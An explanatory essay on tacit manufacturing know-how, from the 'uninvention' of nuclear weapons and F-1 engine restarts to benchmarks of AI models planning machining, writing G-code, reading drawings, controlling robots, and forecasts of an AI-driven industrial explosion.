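A whole society, like a firm, may be able to forget how to make something. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) drew on the history of nuclear weapons and the recollections of people who had designed them. They argued that designers rely heavily on tacit knowledge, and that if design work stopped and the designers had no successors to teach, the weapons would become "uninvented" in an "important (though qualified) sense". Anyone who wanted them again would have to partly reinvent them, because copying old designs would not be enough.

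The main objection is that rebuilding is usually faster than inventing. People who rebuild know the product can work, so they have reason to persist, as the Glasgow physicists did. They often have old documents and samples, and may have better tools than the original makers did. The writer Jonathan Schell argued that the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons can't be erased. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes the policy analyst Christopher Ford, who replies that relearning can be "terribly hard" after a long absence. Both could be right, since relearning can be very hard and still easier than inventing.

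In 1992 Rocketdyne estimated that it could restart production of an improved F-1 for $315 million, about 18% of the $1.77 billion that Day gives for the original eight-year development, with both figures in 1991 dollars. The comparison is rough, since the estimate apparently left out the cost of reactivating the test stands and Rocketdyne had an interest in making the project look affordable. The company also still had 248 employees with F-1 experience and another 76 retirees available to help, an advantage that a restart today would not have.

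Rocketdyne did restart production of another engine, for the Delta rocket, in 1989, 21 years after the line had stopped. The agency that struggled with Fogbank was making usable material again by spring 2008, about a year after it found the faulty batches, but it had already spent several years preparing.

The forgetting formula can't be used to predict how fast people could rebuild after a gap this long, because Benkard's estimate measures how efficiently people work on a running production line. With δ at 0.96, less than one part in ten thousand of a firm's experience would remain after 20 years, and a restarted plant would be back at the beginning of its learning curve. That calculation leaves out drawings, test results and old engines, which don't disappear at 4% a month.

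These examples favour the objection, but none of them tests the case MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind, in which a whole generation of designers disappears without training successors. Rocketdyne had surviving staff, and the Fogbank team had some records and a pilot plant. Even so, Fogbank fits MacKenzie and Spinardi's description of renewed development quite well, because staff began by following the old process but had to discover something its inventors had never known.

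"Uninvented" still seems too strong a word for a technology whose documents and samples survive. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) discusses how to make disarmament hard to reverse, and treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of "unmaking" a weapons complex. Other parts include dismantling the network of materials and institutions that supports the weapons and changing what the weapons mean to people.

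## What tests show about AI models' practical knowledge of making things

The young engineers who took apart the F-1 had the plans but had never built an engine like it. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, starts from a similar position. Its developers train it largely on text, which covers a great deal of engineering but much less of what machinists show each other at the machine. It may still have picked up some know-how that manuals omit, because machinists also explain things online. It might also work out other details from physics, as an engineer can with the slender shaft. The simplest way to find out is to ask a model how to make something and have an expert check the answer.

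### The brass part

Karvonen, an AI researcher and former machinist, published a test of this kind in April 2025. He tested Claude 3.5 and 3.7, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, o1-pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. He showed the models the slender brass part described earlier and asked for a detailed plan to make it on a computer-controlled lathe and milling machine. The part has threads, two flat faces cut into its round surface and several small holes. He says most machinists in a prototype shop would consider it routine.

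Most of the models failed before they got to the machining, because they could not describe the part. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic missed the flats or the holes, or added a nonexistent hole along the part's length. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified most of the main features in about one attempt in four, but it always missed the small radius in the corners of the flats, which a machinist needs to know to choose the cutter.

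Gemini's plans were therefore the only ones worth checking for other mistakes, and Karvonen found many. Gemini usually planned to grip one end of the part in a block, machine the features at the other end, then turn the block 90 degrees to drill the last hole. But that hole was in the end still inside the block, where no drill could reach it. The plans also didn't account for bending or chatter. When he asked about chatter directly, Gemini gave the textbook answer, a tailstock. It never suggested starting with an oversized bar and making a single deep cut, as he would, contrary to textbook advice. He compared Gemini to "someone who can parrot textbook knowledge".

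He blames a lack of training data, because so much of machining is tacit, but his examples only partly support this. Anyone who pictures the set-up can see the problem with the blocked hole, even without inside knowledge of the trade. The rule about parts longer than three diameters is common enough that the training text probably included it, so Gemini seems to have failed to apply the rule rather than lacked it. Only the oversized bar clearly involves know-how that people pass on in person.

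The test covered one part, and one person judged the plans by reading them. He has since published the answer, which makes the test harder to repeat fairly. If a later model's plan includes the oversized bar, that may come from his article.

He tried newer models in 2026 and reported essentially no progress, even with Claude Fable 5. Some identified the part's features more accurately, but their reasoning about it hadn't improved. For example, a preview version of DeepSeek V4 identified both flats and the cross-hole, then proposed standing the part upright and drilling down into its end, although the hole goes in from the side.

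A benchmark from August 2026 gives more hopeful results on a related skill, turning written descriptions into computer simulations of mechanical systems. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tests open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and finds that larger and newer ones keep doing better.

The two findings are compatible because a computer can check a simulation automatically, whereas judging a machining set-up takes an expert or a real machine. Karvonen argues that models became good at programming partly because developers could score the results automatically during training, and that physical work is much harder to score this way. If he is right, models should improve first at the engineering tasks that software can score.

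### Two lathe parts and a mark scheme

Software can also mark machining plans, up to a point. *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts* describes a test that Andy, a mechanical engineer and co-founder of the firm Amodo, built over a weekend in 2026. He gave models, including Claude Opus 4.6, drawings of two parts and asked for a list of lathe operations in a fixed format. A program then ran 30 to 50 pass/fail checks on each plan, such as whether rough cuts came before finishing cuts and whether the final diameters were within tolerance. The score was the percentage of checks passed.

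The models did better than those Karvonen tested a year earlier. Some runs produced a working plan for the simpler part. The models usually put the operations in the right order and aimed for the middle of the tolerance range. Every model also rejected a bar that Andy had included as a trap, which was thick enough for the part but so short that it left only 5 mm for gripping it and cutting the part off.

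No run produced a fully working plan for the harder part. Models confused a 12 mm diameter with an 8 mm one, or stopped a cut too early, leaving not enough room to separate the part from the bar. They also omitted steps that they had handled correctly elsewhere, such as supporting the free end. They often returned nothing that the program could score, and Claude Opus 4.6 was particularly prone to getting lost in long reasoning.

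Andy then let the models review their plans before submitting them. He tried this with no guidance, with a one-sentence reminder, and with 20 lines of hints about common mistakes. None of these reviews improved the scores, so the models' mistakes were not just slips that a second reading would catch.

#### Why 95% can mean scrap

A plan that scores 95% on 40 checks has failed two of them. Choosing a chuck with four jaws instead of three only loses the machinist some setup time, but forgetting to support the free end lets the part bend away from the tool, which makes every later dimension wrong. Andy found that the last few percentage points usually included at least one mistake as serious as the unsupported end, so he counts most plans below 100% as failures.

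The arithmetic resembles that of yield across many production steps. If a model passes each check with probability p, and the checks are independent, the chance that it passes all n is

P = pⁿ

With 40 checks, a model that passes each one 95% of the time produces a perfect plan 13% of the time. At 99% per check, that rises to 67%. To produce a perfect plan 90% of the time, the model would have to pass each check about 99.7% of the time.

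Real mistakes are not independent, because forgetting one support can make a model fail several later checks. A low score may therefore come from a single gap, and Andy expects scores to jump once models apply certain steps consistently.

A mark scheme also depends on one engineer's idea of a good plan. This one calls for a rough cut before a finishing cut, so the single deep pass recommended for the brass part would probably lose marks. Fixed checks catch omissions well but may penalise techniques that experienced machinists use.

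### Reading the drawing

Both tests began with a picture, so some of the failures may have had little to do with machining. In October 2026, *LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separately tested how well models read drawings. It asked 11 models 377 questions about 107 complete drawings from mechanical engineering, architecture and transport. An answer earned a mark only if all its essential content was right.

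GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with 58.8% on the mechanical drawings and an average of 52.7% across the three fields. Li and colleagues chose drawings and questions that demand reasoning, so the scores don't mean models misread half of an ordinary drawing. They did not test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which may do better.

Part of the trouble comes from how models handle large images. When Li and colleagues gave four models overlapping sections of each drawing as well as the whole sheet, the average score rose from 36% to 49%, with no extra training in engineering. But in a sample of errors, the largest group, 47%, were failures to work out how things on the sheet related to each other, while only 12% were failures to understand a local detail. Machinists have to work out these relationships all the time, for instance when a hole appears as a circle in one view and as a pair of dashed lines in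 another.

### Code that drives the machine

A factory can avoid much of this problem by giving the model a computer-aided design (CAD) file, which contains the exact shape. The model then has to write G-code, the list of commands and coordinates that moves the tool.

Early results on simple parts were encouraging. For *Large language models for G-code generation in CNC machining* (June 2025), Šket, Potočnik and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o for code to face a block and make five holes in it. In simulation, GPT-3.5's code drove the tool into the block, while GPT-4o's made the part correctly. GPT-4o also found three errors that the researchers had planted in another program, including a spindle speed 100 times too high. GPT-3.5 reported none. However, the request for code listed the tools, cutting speeds and feed rates, so the researchers had made many of a machinist's decisions themselves.

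#### The missing pocket

In *CNC Milling Optimization via Intelligent Algorithms* (January 2026), researchers at the Technical University of Cluj-Napoca in Romania asked ChatGPT to revise a working program for milling an aluminium car part, to improve quality and shorten the cycle time. They used the version of ChatGPT available in late 2024 or early 2025. They then milled three parts with the original program and three with ChatGPT's.

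The cycle time fell by 34%, from 2 minutes 39 seconds to 1 minute 45 seconds (printed in the abstract as 2.39 and 1.45 minutes). But 45 of the 54 seconds saved came from leaving out a pocket, a recess that the drawing required, so the parts were scrap. The other nine seconds were about 8% of the time originally spent on everything else. Average surface roughness fell from 0.68 to 0.11 micrometres, but the drawing allowed 3.2, so the original surface was already smooth enough.

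ChatGPT had also removed the commands that compensate for each tool's length and those that return the machine to a safe position. The researchers had to correct the code by hand before they could run it without breaking a tool.

Their request didn't say that the part had to stay the same shape, because no engineer would need to be told. This is another case of mismatched salience. A current model may well not make the same mistake, and one rewritten program can't show how often the older model made it. *CNC Milling Optimization via Intelligent Algorithms* suggests that ChatGPT deleted the longest operation because its training favours short output, but the experiment couldn't test this.

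#### A hundred parts in simulation

In November 2026, *MillBill* tested newer models on many more parts. It gave AI agents (models that can run programs and use files) CAD files for 100 parts to mill. Agents built on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote their own software to analyse each shape and produce the G-code. They had $2 to spend per part and got no feedback on the result. A simulator then ran the G-code and measured how much of the finished surface was within 0.1 mm of the design.

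The researchers compared these agents with their own system, also called MillBill. In that system, a much smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, chooses the operations, tools and cutting settings, and conventional software calculates every movement of the tool. The software then simulates the cut and reports the errors so the model can revise the plan. The last column of the table counts the parts whose score rounds to 100.0% in the paper's part-by-part results.

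| System | Average surface within 0.1 mm | Parts scoring 100.0% |
|---|---|---|
| MillBill with Qwen3.8-27B | 97.4% | 1 of 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra agent | 94.3% | 29 of 99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 agent | 83.0% | 14 of 100 |
| Qwen3.8-27B agent writing its own code | 7.9% | 0 of 82 |

MillBill had the best average but made almost no perfect parts. The GPT-6 Astra agent got far more parts completely right but did very badly on a few others, including one with only 1.1% of its surface within tolerance. Neither column alone is enough to decide which system a workshop should prefer. A 0.2% shortfall may be extra metal that another pass would remove, or a gouge that can ruin the part. The comparison also favours MillBill because it got feedback from the simulator that produced the scores.

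When the researchers took the language model out of MillBill and ran its standard plan, the average score was still 97.0%, a result not shown in the table. That plan came from written rules, a list of 75 cutters, and formulas for cutting speed and force. Adding Qwen3.8-27B raised the average by about a third of a percentage point. When the same model wrote its own code, it scored below the 10.6% that an uncut block of metal would have scored on those parts. The knowledge needed to do well on this test is therefore mostly explicit, and engineers had already put it into software.

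The GPT-6 Astra agent's score is still impressive, because it had to write that kind of software from scratch for each part. Both it and the Claude agent mostly made mistakes in converting coordinates when the part was turned on its side, and in allowing for the size of the tool.

These scores don't contradict Karvonen's poor opinion of the models, because the simulator leaves out most of what he complained about. *MillBill* does not model how the workpiece is clamped, and its tools never bend, vibrate or wear. A slender shaft that would bend out of tolerance on a real machine could come out perfect in a simulator like this.

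### Novices with a model to ask

A person following a model's advice can do the physical work it cannot, and may notice some of its mistakes. The closest randomised trial of such help took place in a biology laboratory, not in manufacturing. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with goals but no teacher or written procedure. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet only or the internet plus the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

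Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). A difference of one person is very little evidence either way. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that about 19% would succeed with the internet and 40% with a model. The trial produced far fewer successes than they needed to detect a moderate effect.

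Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. People with models tended to get further through the tasks, even when they did not finish them. This analysis came after the main result, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison planned in advance.

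Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. That fits Collins's category of ostensive knowledge, which is easier to show than to describe. People who used the models more did not do noticeably better on the task where the researchers could check this. Of those with access to the models, 40% never sent one a picture of their work.

One result also suggests that practical skills don't always need a teacher. The researchers had expected one task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group succeeded at it.

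The trial can't show how much current models would help a factory, because AI companies have released several generations of models since and a plant's staff are rarely complete novices. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, whereas trained people can. If so, models would help most where absorptive capacity is already high, as the stolen documents did in East Germany. A trial in which machinists set up an unfamiliar process with and without a model would test this much more directly.

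### Running the machine

The Cluj-Napoca test was the only machining test described here that cut any metal, and it used the oldest version of ChatGPT still of practical interest. The researchers had simulation software that could find collisions and shape errors, but they ran the machine anyway because the surface and dimensions also depend on how the tool bends, how the part and its clamps vibrate, and how everything expands as it warms up. Karvonen calls a written plan one of the easiest parts of the job. A machinist still has to choose the exact tool, check that its holder will clear the part, and work out how to make the part quickly and cheaply in quantity. Andy likewise expects that even after a model passes a much harder version of his test, unforeseen problems will remain before a machine shop can mostly run itself.

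A plan for the brass shaft could pass every check and still lack instructions for what to do when the surface turns dull after the three-hundredth part. The tool may be worn, the new bar may be harder than the last one, or the grip may have loosened. The machinist finds the cause by listening, measuring and changing one thing at a time. To test a model on this, someone would have to run its plan until such faults appeared, give the model the measurements, and see whether its next instruction helped.

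The person running the machine would also have to follow the instructions literally. A skilled machinist might shorten the overhang or slow the feed without thinking, and the model would get credit for the result. A novice would not make those corrections, but might damage the machine. It would probably be fairest to use a skilled machinist who stepped in only to prevent damage and wrote down every correction. Those notes would list some of what the plan left out, but not corrections the machinist made out of habit without noticing.

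## Whether AI can acquire know-how that nobody wrote down

A machinist who corrects a cut without noticing leaves no written record of it for an AI model to read. In 2014 the economist David Autor used the name "Polanyi's paradox" for the general problem that people can do tasks they can't describe. Such tasks are hard to program because somebody has to state the rules that a conventional program follows. Autor used the paradox to explain why computers had taken over work that follows set procedures but not work that needs judgement and common sense.

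Machine learning offers a way round the problem, as Autor recognised. Engineers collect examples, such as photographs labelled with the objects in them, and a training procedure adjusts a model until its answers match the labels, so nobody has to explain how to recognise a chair. In a factory, each example would pair a situation that a machinist faced with the action he took, and the model would learn to respond to each situation with an action close to his.

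This method needs no description from the machinist, but it does need a record of whatever he was responding to. Suppose he turns a certain kind of bar at 2,000 revolutions a minute but drops to 1,400 when he hears chatter coming, which happens on one bar in ten. If the records include the bar and the speed but not the sound, they contain two different answers to what looks like the same question. A model trained to minimise the average squared error will settle between them:

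f(x) = 0.9 × 2,000 + 0.1 × 1,400 = 1,940

That speed is too fast for the bars that are about to chatter and slightly too slow for the rest. A million more records of the same kind would not help, but recording the sound with a microphone might.

Researchers have looked for better examples in experts' decisions, in conversations with staff, and in the data from machines and robots.

### Working out rules from experts' decisions

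*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could study what experts do and write out rules for others to follow. The experiment used maths tutoring, where a tutor has to respond to a child's mistake. An earlier research group had collected 700 short conversations between tutors and young pupils, each ending with a pupil's mistake and a novice tutor's reply. Expert teachers had written the replies they would have given instead.

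The earlier group had also interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into a three-step guide: identify the type of error, choose a strategy, and decide what the strategy is for. Cho and colleagues treated this guide as the best account experts could give of their own work. They then gave GPT-4o 320 of the conversations and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. One typical guide had eight steps, including acknowledging the child's effort before explaining anything, asking questions that lead the child to the error, and finishing with encouragement.

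Finally, they recruited about 500 people who had never tutored maths, gave each group different guidance, and asked each person to reply to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring.

| Guidance given to novices | Average points below the expert's reply |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Three steps from the interviews | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps, written without seeing any conversations | 0.48 |
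| GPT-4o's steps from the conversations, limited to three | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's steps from the conversations, with no limit | −0.09 |

Novices with the last guide roughly matched the experts on this measure, and did about half a point better than novices with the interview guide. When GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, it did a quarter of a point better with the last guide than with the interview guide.

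The paper's title claims more than this. Compared with the interview guide, the new guide clearly improved only how caring the novices' replies were; it did not clearly make them more useful. About 60% of the replies written with the new guide opened with praise such as "Great job" or "Good try", which is an easy habit to copy. The figure was about 40% for the guide GPT-4o produced without seeing any conversations. Nobody measured whether a child learned more. When eight experienced tutors rated a sample of replies, their ranking agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's overall (correlation 0.71) but less well on usefulness (0.54).

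The interview guide was also a weak baseline, because it lists ten possible strategies without explaining when to use each one. Four experts asked to write advice for beginners might have produced a better guide.

Some of what GPT-4o extracted was already in the written record. When Cho and colleagues replaced the guide it had drawn from conversations with general teaching tips from two university websites, the overall quality of GPT-4o's replies did not differ significantly. The replies based on the conversations were still 0.4 to 0.6 points more useful, so the conversations supplied something the general tips lacked. A much weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, gained nothing from the method.

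In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer support agents at a software company as it introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. The assistant had learned from past conversations, including those of the best agents. Agents with access to it resolved about 15% more problems an hour on average. Novices gained most and the most experienced agents gained little, as one would expect if the assistant was passing on habits that experienced agents already had.

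Neither study involved physical work. Tutors and support agents who work by text read messages and write replies, so the transcript contains most of what they saw and everything they did. A machining program contains the final cuts but not the sound of the cutting, the feel of the chips or the machinist's reason for changing the speed.

#### Exceptions and changing standards

A model can also learn a rule but miss its exceptions. If an exception arises in one job in 500, the chance that a set of 320 examples contains no instance of it is

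(1 − 1/500)³²⁰ ≈ 0.53

If an exception to a rule occurs about once in 500 examples, a factory would need about 1,500 examples for a 95% chance of including even one. A single exception among 1,500 examples is hard to tell from a mistake, yet experienced staff are often most valuable in these cases. An interviewer can ask a machinist when he would break the rule, but a model trained only on observations of his work has no exception to learn from until he breaks it.

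Learning from decisions may work better for collective tacit knowledge, the shared judgement that Collins thought nobody could yet make explicit. Correcting a child kindly depends partly on such judgement, and GPT-4o handled it well, probably because people have written so much about it. An inspection model could similarly learn which tool marks matter to a customer from thousands of accepted and rejected shafts, without anyone stating the standard.

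But the standard can change. If a maker of medical valves complains and the inspectors become stricter, a model trained on last year's decisions will keep passing shafts that meet only the old standard until someone supplies new examples. The factory would still need people who talk to customers and know when the old examples have become wrong. Collins and Ribeiro made a similar point about the bread machine, which relies on its owner to judge the loaf.

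### Asking the people who know

Relational knowledge is know-how that somebody could explain if asked, so it doesn't need to be inferred. Madsen and colleagues got a good deal of it by asking operators what they did in unusual situations. Such interviews take time, and the interviewer has to find the right people and think of the right questions.

In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025) designed an AI agent to gather unwritten knowledge by talking to staff. Its task was to describe a company data table. The agent starts with a junior employee, asks a question, revises its description, scores it and lists what is missing. It then either asks the same person another question or moves on to someone else, giving priority to anyone the employee has mentioned.

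They tested the agent in 864 simulations of companies with 20 to 200 employees. At the start of each simulation, one employee knew everything about the table. Facts then spread to colleagues like an infection, at a rate that declined over time:

β(t) = β₀·e^(−γt)

β₀ is the initial rate at which people pass a fact on, and γ sets how quickly they stop. The result is a company in which many people know a little and few know much, which is probably true of most factories.

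In 820 simulations (94.9%), the agent's final description mentioned every column of the table, though having the column names from the start made this easier. On five-point scales, an AI judge gave the column descriptions an average of 4.4 for faithfulness to the original but only 2.7 for coherence.

The agent could often manage without the one person who knew everything. In companies of 200 people, it reached that person in only 14% of runs, and reaching them made almost no difference to how faithful the description was. It needed an average of 36 contacts in these companies, including repeat visits, compared with about nine in companies of 20. In a factory, an agent like this might piece together what the day shift, the night shift and the maintenance crew each know about one machine.

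However, the simulations left out the hardest parts. The employees were language models whose knowledge the researchers had supplied as text, so all of it was already in words. The agent also had a defined target to look for. If nobody at a plant has heard of starting with an oversized brass bar, its records will have no empty "size of bar" column to prompt the question. Zuin and colleagues report that their company, Kunumi, is trying the agent with real employees and that early results show better documentation, but they give no figures.

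Even an imperfect AI interviewer could make more manuals worth writing. If it cut the cost of writing the shaft firm's manual from $400,000 to $100,000, the manual would pay for itself at the first plant instead of the fourth.

#### Teaching a replacement

The simulated employees had no jobs to lose, but a real machinist may suspect that the system asking about his tricks will be used to replace him or to let the firm hire someone cheaper. He can answer each question truthfully but volunteer nothing, as some of the laser builders Collins interviewed did, and an interviewer who doesn't know the trade will not notice what is missing.

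Szulanski found that when firms transferred practices internally, the motivation of the people sharing them mattered little, but those people were helping colleagues in another unit and kept their own jobs. A firm could pay staff for what they contribute or guarantee their jobs. Either would make the interviews more expensive, and a guarantee would motivate staff only as far as they trusted the firm to keep it.

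Observation has a similar problem, since workers who know a model is learning from them may change how they work. But hiding a skill while using it eight hours a day is harder than leaving it out of an interview.

### Records from machine shops

Factory machines already produce data from which AI could learn some know-how that nobody wrote down. Sensors can record a lathe's vibration and power during each cut, and inspectors can measure the finished part. Given enough pairs of recordings and measurements, a model could learn which vibrations come before a bad surface, including some that no machinist can hear, without anyone describing the sound that warns a machinist.

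Failures may be too rare for an AI to learn from quickly. If the shaft plant makes 20,000 shafts a month and scraps 1%, it gets 200 examples of failure, divided among worn tools, hard brass, loose grips and other causes. The sensors also have to detect the signs of those failures. A machinist who runs a thumbnail along an edge can feel a tiny burr that a vibration sensor on the spindle would miss.

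Collecting data from many factories would help, but factories rarely share it. CloudNC, a London company, makes software that writes programs for computer-controlled cutting machines. Its chief executive, Theo Saville, says in *Can AI help America make stuff again?* (Kahn, 2025) that each factory keeps its data to itself, and that neither machine makers nor sellers of programming software have it. When a part is new, he says, the know-how exists only in the operators' heads.

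Many factories keep the programs that worked, but almost none record the approaches that failed, and successes alone don't show where failure begins. If every shaft in the records stuck out less than three diameters from its grip, a model can't predict from those records whether four diameters would be slightly worse or disastrous. It would also need the formula for how a beam bends, or data from scrapped shafts.

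CloudNC responded by opening its own factory in Essex, where 15 people make parts for paying customers and the company records what happens. Saville and his co-founder spent eight years developing the software. It combines conventional programs with small AI models, each of which handles one subproblem. Saville counts about 30 of these, including vibration, heat and the build-up of metal chips.

The software is in commercial use. MSP Manufacturing, an Indiana firm that makes aircraft parts, told Kahn that one part used to take 90 minutes to program and now takes the software seven, plus another 15 for an operator to refine the result. That is a large saving, about three-quarters of the time, but the figures come from a satisfied customer and describe only one part, so other parts may save less.

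Each correction the operator made in those 15 minutes is a small example of know-how the software still lacked. If CloudNC could collect corrections from hundreds of workshops, it would have the kind of data that Saville says nobody has, but a customer that makes parts for fighter jets may not agree to share its corrections.

MSP lets operators use the software only after they have produced a part on their own. The firm's president says the staff have adopted the software readily, and that some have improved their programming to be allowed to use it. The rule is sensible, because someone who has never programmed a part would not know what to correct. It also ensures that the firm keeps training people to program parts. Nearly 70% of American machinists are over 45, so a shop that let beginners rely on the software might have nobody able to check its output in 15 years.

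### Robots

Software can hold a programmer's know-how, but somatic tacit knowledge, such as a welder's steady hand, also needs a machine that can move. Robots can acquire movements in two main ways. People can guide a robot through a task many times while it records camera images and its motions, and engineers then train a model to reproduce the motions from the images. Or the robot can practise, usually in simulation, while a training procedure reinforces the movements that score well. Neither method requires anyone to explain the movement. The robot also doesn't need to move as a person would, which fits Collins's view that this kind of knowledge is tacit because of the limits of the human body.

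In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested how far general language models get without any such training. They work with Anthropic, which makes Claude, and they compared several versions of Claude with models from other companies. In one set of tests, the models controlled a simulated robot arm to do kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. After each movement, the model received pictures of the scene and readings from force sensors in the gripper, then chose the next movement.

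The models completed between 0 and 5.5% of these tasks, with Claude Mythos Preview doing best. Newer models were better than older ones at reaching and gripping objects, but a single uncorrected mistake usually made the attempt fail. Misjudging position caused some of the failures. When the researchers added a cursor that the model could move over the picture to find out what was at that point and how far away it was, Mythos Preview's success rate on a subset of ten tasks rose from 6% to 32%.

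They also paired the models with MolmoAct, a smaller model trained to turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. Success rose sharply for every model. Yet on the 40 standard tasks, every pair did worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview did worse than some older Claude models because it too often replaced good movements with its own.

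The language models were more useful on unfamiliar tasks. Berman and colleagues invented three tasks that MolmoAct could not do. Several language models made some progress on them with MolmoAct's help, but only Mythos Preview solved a substantial share. The skill in the movements seems to have come from training on movement, while the language model could sometimes detect when a familiar movement was wrong for the job. These models did not acquire the skill itself from the technical literature, though companies have released stronger models since.

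#### Writing the rule instead of riding the bicycle

The models were better at writing programs to control a robot than at moving its joints directly. Several wrote code that kept a simulated four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, long enough for the researchers to consider it stable. A computer program can calculate a balancing formula fast enough to use it, which Polanyi's cyclist cannot.

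Language models themselves are far too slow to balance a legged robot in real time. The researchers estimate that this takes about 83 commands a second, while the models managed one every 2.5 to five seconds, roughly 200 to 400 times too slow. The researchers therefore paused the simulation while the model decided. An arm bolted to a bench stays upright while it waits for a command, so they consider light manufacturing a plausible early use.

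None of the programs or training procedures the models wrote could get a simulated humanoid robot to stand up from the floor. No model tested on a real four-legged robot could complete one lap of an office corridor. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 noticed a small rubbish bin, judged that it was out of the robot's way, then walked the robot into it and dragged the bin a couple of metres.

#### Learning from practice

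Practice helped the models, but mostly over short periods. On the simplest control problems, newer models started little better than older ones but outperformed them on later attempts. In the kitchen tests, deleting most of the earlier history of an attempt made little difference to most models, so they were probably not learning much as they went. A few practice runs helped the models plan a route down a simple L-shaped corridor, but on a longer course, two of the strongest models still failed every trial after 20 practice runs.

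Failed attempts cost almost nothing in a simulation, but in a workshop they use up material. A robot that succeeded 5.5% of the time would need about 18 attempts for each good part. If each blank cost $10, that would take about $180 of metal, not counting broken tools.

Practising in simulation first avoids most of that waste, but a robot can learn only from what the engineers put into the simulation. If the circuit-board robot had practised on a million simulated green boards, it would still have failed when the factory gave it a yellow one.

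## How quickly AI could turn a written design into factory output

If AI could choose a factory's trials, direct its staff and eventually run its robots, a plant might get from a drawing to steady output in weeks instead of months. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought expect much more. Their paper *The industrial explosion* (2025) describes three stages. AI first directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then take over the physical work, and the robots and their factories copy themselves about once a year. Finally, very small machines build almost any structure physics allows. Nobody has such machines yet, so the first two stages matter more to a plant that must produce a new design by a deadline.

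Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast robot-run industry could grow. He uses US government tables for 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, but no new production technology. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, because extra machines would have no workers to run them. If factories could make the workers too, they could reinvest far more. Binder finds that output could then double about once a year, or in well under two years if he allows for construction time. Davidson has since discussed the case for doubling every week with the philosopher Will MacAskill, in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*

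These rates apply to an industry that already runs itself. Binder expects the whole economy to take several years to double its output after AGI arrives, because it would start with few robots and too few machine tools to make more. Doubling in four years is growth of 19% a year, while a tenfold rise in five years is 58%. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to improve how people work, while Binder holds technology fixed, so the forecasts aren't strictly comparable. But the gap suggests the fastest forecasts depend heavily on AI finding better ways to produce things.

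Someone who reposted a Forethought interview with Binder to an effective altruism forum thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion is possible but had said "very little about its likelihood". The likelihood depends on whether the AI knows, or can work out, what the drawing leaves out, and whether it can act through people or robots and get through the trials faster than people do. It also depends on whether the plant can buy or build machines, materials and a supply chain.

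### Knowing what the drawing leaves out

A travelling expert, such as a Soviet steel specialist, could train workers at only one plant at a time, but a company could run copies of the same AI at every plant, and a fix that worked at one could reach the others the same day. An AI could also use physics to work out some of what drawings omit. Japan's experience shows how much people with the right training can do with written knowledge.

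So far, though, even strong models have made mistakes in planning how to machine a part that would ruin it. They also lack know-how that isn't in their training text. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes a passage on this problem of unwritten knowledge in organisations by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to change the economy slowly.

However, an AI could learn what it doesn't know at the start by watching the line, questioning the staff and running tests, as a newly hired engineer would. Narayanan accepts that AI must now learn by doing, and gives self-driving cars as an example in his World Bank slides on *AI as Normal Technology*. He therefore expects slow progress, because AI can't learn from use until people adopt it. So the dispute is largely about how fast AI can learn from practice.

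Suppose an AI learned ten times as much from each unit as people do. On the 80% learning curve, it would reach at the tenth unit the cost that people reach at the hundredth. At any given level of output, its unit cost would be

10^−0.322 ≈ 0.48

or 48% of theirs. That is a large gain, but it happens only once. Each further doubling of output would still cut the cost by 20%, as before.

### Working through people and robots

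Until robots improve, an AI would have to work mostly through people, though it might not need very many. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) consider factories that could make 10 million humanoid robots a year, about 600 times the 2025 total. They estimate that these factories would take about 40,000 construction workers to build and 40,000 to 120,000 operators to run. They think most of the jobs need no advanced skills, so firms could train staff during construction. Coaching from an AI might shorten the training.

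The totals don't show the need for specialists. The battery plant in Georgia faced an expected delay of months after losing a few hundred people, some of whom knew how to install its machines. Instructions also don't give a new welder a steady hand. A firm could reserve the delicate work for the few people who can do it, or change the design to require less of it.

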